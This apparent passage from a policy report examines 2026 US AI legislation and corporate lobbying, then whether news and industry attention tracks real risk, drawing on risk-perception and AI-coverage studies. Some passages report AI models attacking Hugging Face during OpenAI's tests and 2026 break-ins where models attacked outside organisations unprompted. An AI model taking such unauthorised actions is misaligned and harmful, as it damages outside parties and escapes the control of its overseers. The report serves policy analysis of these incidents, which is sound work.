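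The draft fits poorly with Sacks's theory. A company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to propose that evaluators certify themselves and that the government win in court before it can act. These provisions would have helped every large developer. They fit another kind of capture, in which an industry accepts a weak rule to avoid a stricter one.

At the state level, however, Amodei says that after SB 53 Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and helped Illinois pass the strongest law in the country. Anthropic's own federal draft would then have overridden the Illinois law. Perhaps the company wanted strict state laws mainly to put pressure on Congress, or its state and federal teams were poorly coordinated. Either way, its public warnings were a poor predictor of what it would ask for in private.

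#### OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act

The draft's main rival was the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that they took it from the 269-page Great American AI Act, which they had released as a draft only seven weeks earlier. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but the attack can't have inspired much of it because most of its content was older.

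OpenAI endorsed the bill in mid-September. Rubio-Licht describes it as requiring developers to let outside evaluators into their development process. The requirement would have bound OpenAI itself. The company had resisted tighter rules before, lobbying European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as automatically high-risk, *Time* reported.

But the version of the FRONTIER Act that OpenAI endorsed would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, much as the company had wanted since 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Support for one moderate federal law could reflect sincere concern about safety, a wish to escape stricter state laws, or both. OpenAI's response to the revised bill would be better evidence of its motives, because that version leaves stronger state laws in place.

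### Where Congress stood in December 2026

The alarm in September led to many proposals but no federal law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Senator John Kennedy planned a kill switch bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Introducing a bill requires little of a politician, much as a vague pledge does of a company.

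By 4 December Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals on frontier AI:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised, with a summary published on 19 November | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
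| Release of models | Government can block dangerous ones | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people, and it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improved. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

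The change on state laws was large. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have let Washington block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The summer's incidents, the campaign against preemption and party politics probably all contributed to the change. Democrats had won control of Congress in November and no longer needed to offer as much to get a Republican partner. Obernolte, who had sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking.

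Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control which bills get a vote, but will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

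## Does attention follow the actual risk?

Safety commitments and laws usually deal with dangers that people have noticed. If the news exaggerates a small danger and neglects a larger one, a company can do what the public asks and still protect few people. The easiest way to check for such a mismatch is to look at causes of death, because governments count deaths by cause.

### News coverage of causes of death

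In a 1979 study, the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic read alternate months of two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the results. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Diseases also killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases, and the homicide articles were longer. In a similar count, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found that a single Oregon newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide over 184 days and 111 from all diseases combined. It reported none from diabetes or breast cancer.

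News coverage still doesn't match the risk of death. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease caused 29 percent of these deaths but got 2.8 percent of the coverage in *The New York Times*. Terrorism caused 16 of the roughly 2.35 million deaths, or 0.0007 percent. Its share of coverage was over 18,000 times larger, which works out at about 12 percent. The three outlets covered much the same causes of death despite their different politics.

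The terrorism figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because American newspapers also cover attacks abroad, such as Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, and the American death count leaves out those victims. But a study of a longer period found a similar gap. Calvin Isch searched 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020 for 14 causes of death, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Heart disease got one article for every 323 deaths, while terrorism got 36 articles for every death, the Computational Social Science Lab reports. Changes in death rates explained very little of the change in coverage over time.

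Distorted coverage doesn't necessarily give people distorted beliefs. Combs and Slovic found that people's estimates of how often each cause killed were closely correlated with the number of deaths newspapers reported, even after accounting for the true numbers. But in *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original American data alongside later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much weight to dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the Americans in the original study overestimated how often these causes killed. Across the three datasets, people's estimates depended mainly on how many people they knew who had died of each cause.

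Pachur's datasets are small, with 45 to 85 people each, and he notes that news coverage could still affect how worried people are. His result may also apply poorly to new technologies. Most adults know someone with heart disease, but hardly anyone knows a victim of an escaped AI model, so people have little besides the news on which to judge that risk.

### Why some dangers frighten people more

People's fear of a danger depends on much more than how many deaths they expect from it. In research that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Risk experts ranked it 20th, and their rankings closely followed each hazard's annual deaths. The students and League members thought nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list, but they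 expected a disastrous year to be roughly 100 times worse.

They also rated the character of each hazard. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, including being involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreaded. Later research grouped such qualities into dread, which covers catastrophe and lack of control, and unfamiliarity, which covers harm that is new, delayed or hard to see. Dread was more closely related to how risky people thought something was. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* contrasts nuclear power with cars, which killed nearly 45,000 Americans a year in the mid-1980s but inspired little dread.

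Dread helps explain individual judgements, but a society's reaction to an event can also grow far beyond the damage. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why risks that experts consider minor often cause great public concern and have large social and economic effects. It describes how people learn about most dangers from scientists, reporters, activists and officials, who can make a danger seem larger or smaller by what they choose to pass on. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and regulation, which can spread to other companies and technologies.

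The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this account well. It did limited direct harm, but a class action, several bills and a White House agreement followed, and the agreement included companies with no part in the attack. The same process can make a danger seem smaller, for example when reporters stop covering deaths that happen every day. The account is hard to refute because it fits both strong and weak reactions. The word "amplification" also implies that a danger has a true size, usually the experts' estimate, which the public exaggerates.

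### When a mismatch is reasonable

*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) argued that ordinary people's view of risk is reasonable and in some ways richer than experts', because it takes account of catastrophe, future generations and dread. It also matters whether people chose the risk, as a rock climber does and someone living beside a chemical plant may not have, and whether they can control it, as a driver can by slowing down and an airline passenger can't. An accident that kills 1,000 people in one town can destroy the town, which 1,000 separate deaths across a country would not do. Someone who cares about these things can reasonably want a company to spend more on preventing an explosion than on preventing the same expected number of deaths from pollution.

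Newspapers also have good reasons not to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Almost 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and Our World in Data points out that a headline about it would be the same each morning. A report on a new danger is more likely to tell readers something they don't know.

These arguments support people's priorities but not their factual mistakes. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 30 percent of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, when the reverse was true. Someone can care more about homicide without believing it is more common. It is also hard to see how consent and control could justify giving terrorism a share of attention thousands of times its share of deaths.

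### Which AI dangers get covered

Nobody keeps a comparable count of deaths caused by AI, so it is easier to measure the coverage than to judge whether it is proportionate. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used the language model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects and to sort those effects into categories, with some articles able to fall into several.

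About half the articles (50.6 percent) covered risks to society, mainly economic harm and the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people. A third covered legal risks and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Cognitive risks, which include mental health problems and relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2 percent, and unsafe content, such as material showing child abuse, in 8.3 percent. Existential risks, such as human extinction or losing control of AI, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

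Coverage of AI therefore doesn't depend only on dread. Extinction is the most catastrophic danger, but it got about a seventh as much coverage as risks to society. One reason may be that layoffs and fake videos give reporters new events to cover every week, while on extinction they have only warnings to report. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments likewise thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

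The percentages are rough, because GPT-4o scored only 0.60 on a common measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, when Allaham and colleagues compared its sorting with their own. They also left out the six of their 12 categories that GPT-4o sorted worst, including technical failures, so one of those may have had less coverage than environmental risks.

The same researchers got much better accuracy, 0.90, with a different set of seven categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used these categories to classify 12,385 articles from six countries. For four of the risks, the table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned that risk.

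| Risk | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

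Economic and environmental harm got the most coverage in the United States and South Africa, while malicious use got the most in the other four countries. Problems in how people interact with AI, such as overreliance and loss of independence, got the least coverage, appearing in 9.3 percent of articles overall, and privacy and security got the second least. Both studies used the same news archive and covered the same period, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Both also missed many articles behind paywalls. In the six-country study, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they found.

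#### Left, right and the same technology

Countries may face different dangers from AI, which could justify different coverage, but this explains less well why American outlets differ, since their readers live in the same country. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that malicious use appeared in 43.1 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 36.2 percent from left-leaning ones. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.7 percent from left-leaning ones. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent) and environmental risks less often (0.7 versus 2.4 percent).

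The same label can also cover different worries. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Many of the right-leaning articles concerned bias against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about software that rejected mortgage applications from people of color. A company could please both audiences by announcing that it was fighting bias, as long as it didn't specify which kind.

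#### What researchers write about

Allaham and colleagues compared news coverage with expert opinion, as reflected in the academic papers behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 systems for classifying AI's risks. Malicious use appeared in 71 percent of the papers, ranking third of the seven categories, and ranked second in the news. Misinformation ranked last in the papers, at 46 percent, but was more prominent in the news. In general, the news focused more than the papers on tangible effects on society and less on technical failures.

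This comparison shows what researchers discuss, which can differ from what they fear most. A paper that lists ten risks adds one to the count for each, even if its authors think one is far worse than the rest. The rankings of nuclear power and other familiar hazards were more informative because experts had to order them by risk. But those experts could rely on records of yearly deaths, and AI experts have no such record for AI's worst dangers.

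### Why incident databases don't settle it

Researchers can also compare coverage with a list of actual incidents, but the AI Incident Database takes many of its cases from newspapers, so it is not independent of coverage. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues collected 2,724 articles linked to 529 of the database's incidents, or about five per incident.

Suppose AI causes 100 cases of fraud and 100 wrongful refusals of insurance in a year. Reporters find 50 of the frauds, because the victims come forward, but only five of the refusals, because most customers never learn that software made the decision. A database that relies on those reports will list 50 frauds and five refusals. Fraud will then make up 91 percent of the cases in both the news and the database, so anyone comparing the two may conclude that coverage matches the danger, even though the two harms were equally common.

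Allaham and colleagues' sample of AI news in turn depended partly on the incident database. They searched for news with 40 terms, nine of which came from articles in the database. A kind of harm missing from the database was therefore a little less likely to appear in the sample.

Incident databases group articles by incident, so they can show whether reporters wrote far more about one failure than about a similar one. But they can't show how many failures reporters missed. The AI break-ins of May and June 2026, for example, stayed out of the news for weeks or months. An independent check would need records that don't depend on reporters' interest, such as insurance claims, hospital records or incident reports that companies must file by law.

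### What companies and researchers neglect

If companies' safety work followed the news, the risks that worry the public should also appear in companies' technical documents. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Brainrot* for two risks that they say have had considerable media attention. One is deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let AI do the work. The other is addiction to AI, which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot.

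Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in the documents that seven American and Chinese developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons became more prominent over the last two years. Deskilling and addiction got very little attention. They were also rare in academic research, where only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction and none were about deskilling.

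The method probably makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it was. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched only titles and abstracts, and psychologists who study dependence on chatbots usually publish elsewhere. A search of technical documents could also easily miss OpenAI's parental controls of September 2025, which were a response to harm to a user's mental health. The study leaves out economic and environmental risks, so it can't show whether companies neglect the subjects that newspapers cover most. Still, ten papers out of 18,000 is so few that a better search probably wouldn't change the conclusion much.

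Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for these priorities. Companies have to obey existing laws, which cover discrimination and illegal content better than dependence. They also want products that customers find trustworthy and comfortable to use. Violent text is easier to recognise than a gradual loss of skill, and researchers prefer problems they can make quick progress on. Academics also tend to follow the industry, which has more money and computing power. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own impressions.

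The commercial explanation is especially plausible for addiction. Reducing a chatbot's false statements makes it a better product, but having it encourage people to log off may lose the company business. Wang and colleagues' grades showed a similar pattern, in that companies were much more willing to publish their models' capabilities than their safety test results. If this explanation is right, more coverage of addiction won't produce much technical work unless it also raises the risk of lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

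### Wrong size, wrong time, wrong target

A danger can get much more or much less attention than its harm deserves. Heart disease, which gets too little, is the clearest example. Deskilling may be another, but nobody has measured its harm well enough to be sure. More coverage can help when a danger gets too little attention.

Attention can also come at the wrong time. Slovic and colleagues describe how people rush to buy earthquake insurance after a quake and then buy less as their memories fade, although they may need it just as much. Downs thought social problems were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards. An average over ten years could hide this bad timing, because a danger might get the right amount of coverage in total but nearly all of it after the damage was done. A company that responds to such coverage will make promises too late to prevent the first disaster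 and may drop them before the next.

The public can worry about a real danger but focus on the wrong cause or remedy. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, part of the debate turned to whether the government should ban open-weight models. But the attack came from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and a ban on open models would not have prevented it. More coverage can increase the pressure for a remedy that doesn't work.

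### Dangers that have never happened

Nobody can compare coverage of the worst AI dangers with past deaths, so the right amount of coverage depends on how likely those dangers are, which nobody knows. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is one in a thousand per year, that amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year, and existential risk would deserve far more than 7 percent of AI coverage. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths a year, and 7 percent is much more than it deserves.

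No AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT came out, but this doesn't narrow estimates of the risk much. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 20 percent, four years would still pass without one 41 percent of the time. Today's models are also far more capable than those of 2022, so the early years provide little evidence about the next year. Researchers therefore need other kinds of evidence.

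Capability tests can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous, such as break into a network, before anyone has used it that way. But they don't show how likely the harm is, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how good the defences are. The results can also be ambiguous, as they were in Anthropic's biology tests.

Tests also cover only the dangers their designers thought of, and people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Slovic and colleagues gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a version without three of the six main causes. They should have attributed 47 percent to that category, but their figure was only about double the first group's. Mechanics with around 15 years of experience did almost as badly.

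**Near misses** are harder to dismiss because they really happened. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI models would attack outside organisations without anyone telling them to. But the number of known near misses depends on how hard companies look and how much they disclose. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old test runs, and a company that never searched would have looked safer. Nobody knows how many break-ins to expect for every catastrophe either, because AI has had no catastrophe to compare them with. Aviation has had enough crashes to show which kinds of near miss tend to come before them.

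**Forecasts** estimate the danger itself, but experts are often too confident in their estimates. In one study that Slovic and colleagues cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the correct height, and none of the ranges did. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, all seven ranges would have missed less than 1 percent of the time.

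Nuclear power experts had similar trouble when they had few accidents to learn from. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core meltdown. Official reviewers later wrote that they were certain the study understated its margin of error but could not say by how much. The engineers could at least build their embankment and see when it failed, but nobody will be able to check a forecast of human extinction after the event. Forecasters who accurately predict next year's AI benchmark results may be no better than others at predicting catastrophe.

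A danger that shows up in capability tests, near misses and forecasts deserves more attention than one that shows up in only one of them. But forecasters read test results and news about near misses, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. Heavy coverage of an incident could also raise their estimates, as it raises public fear.
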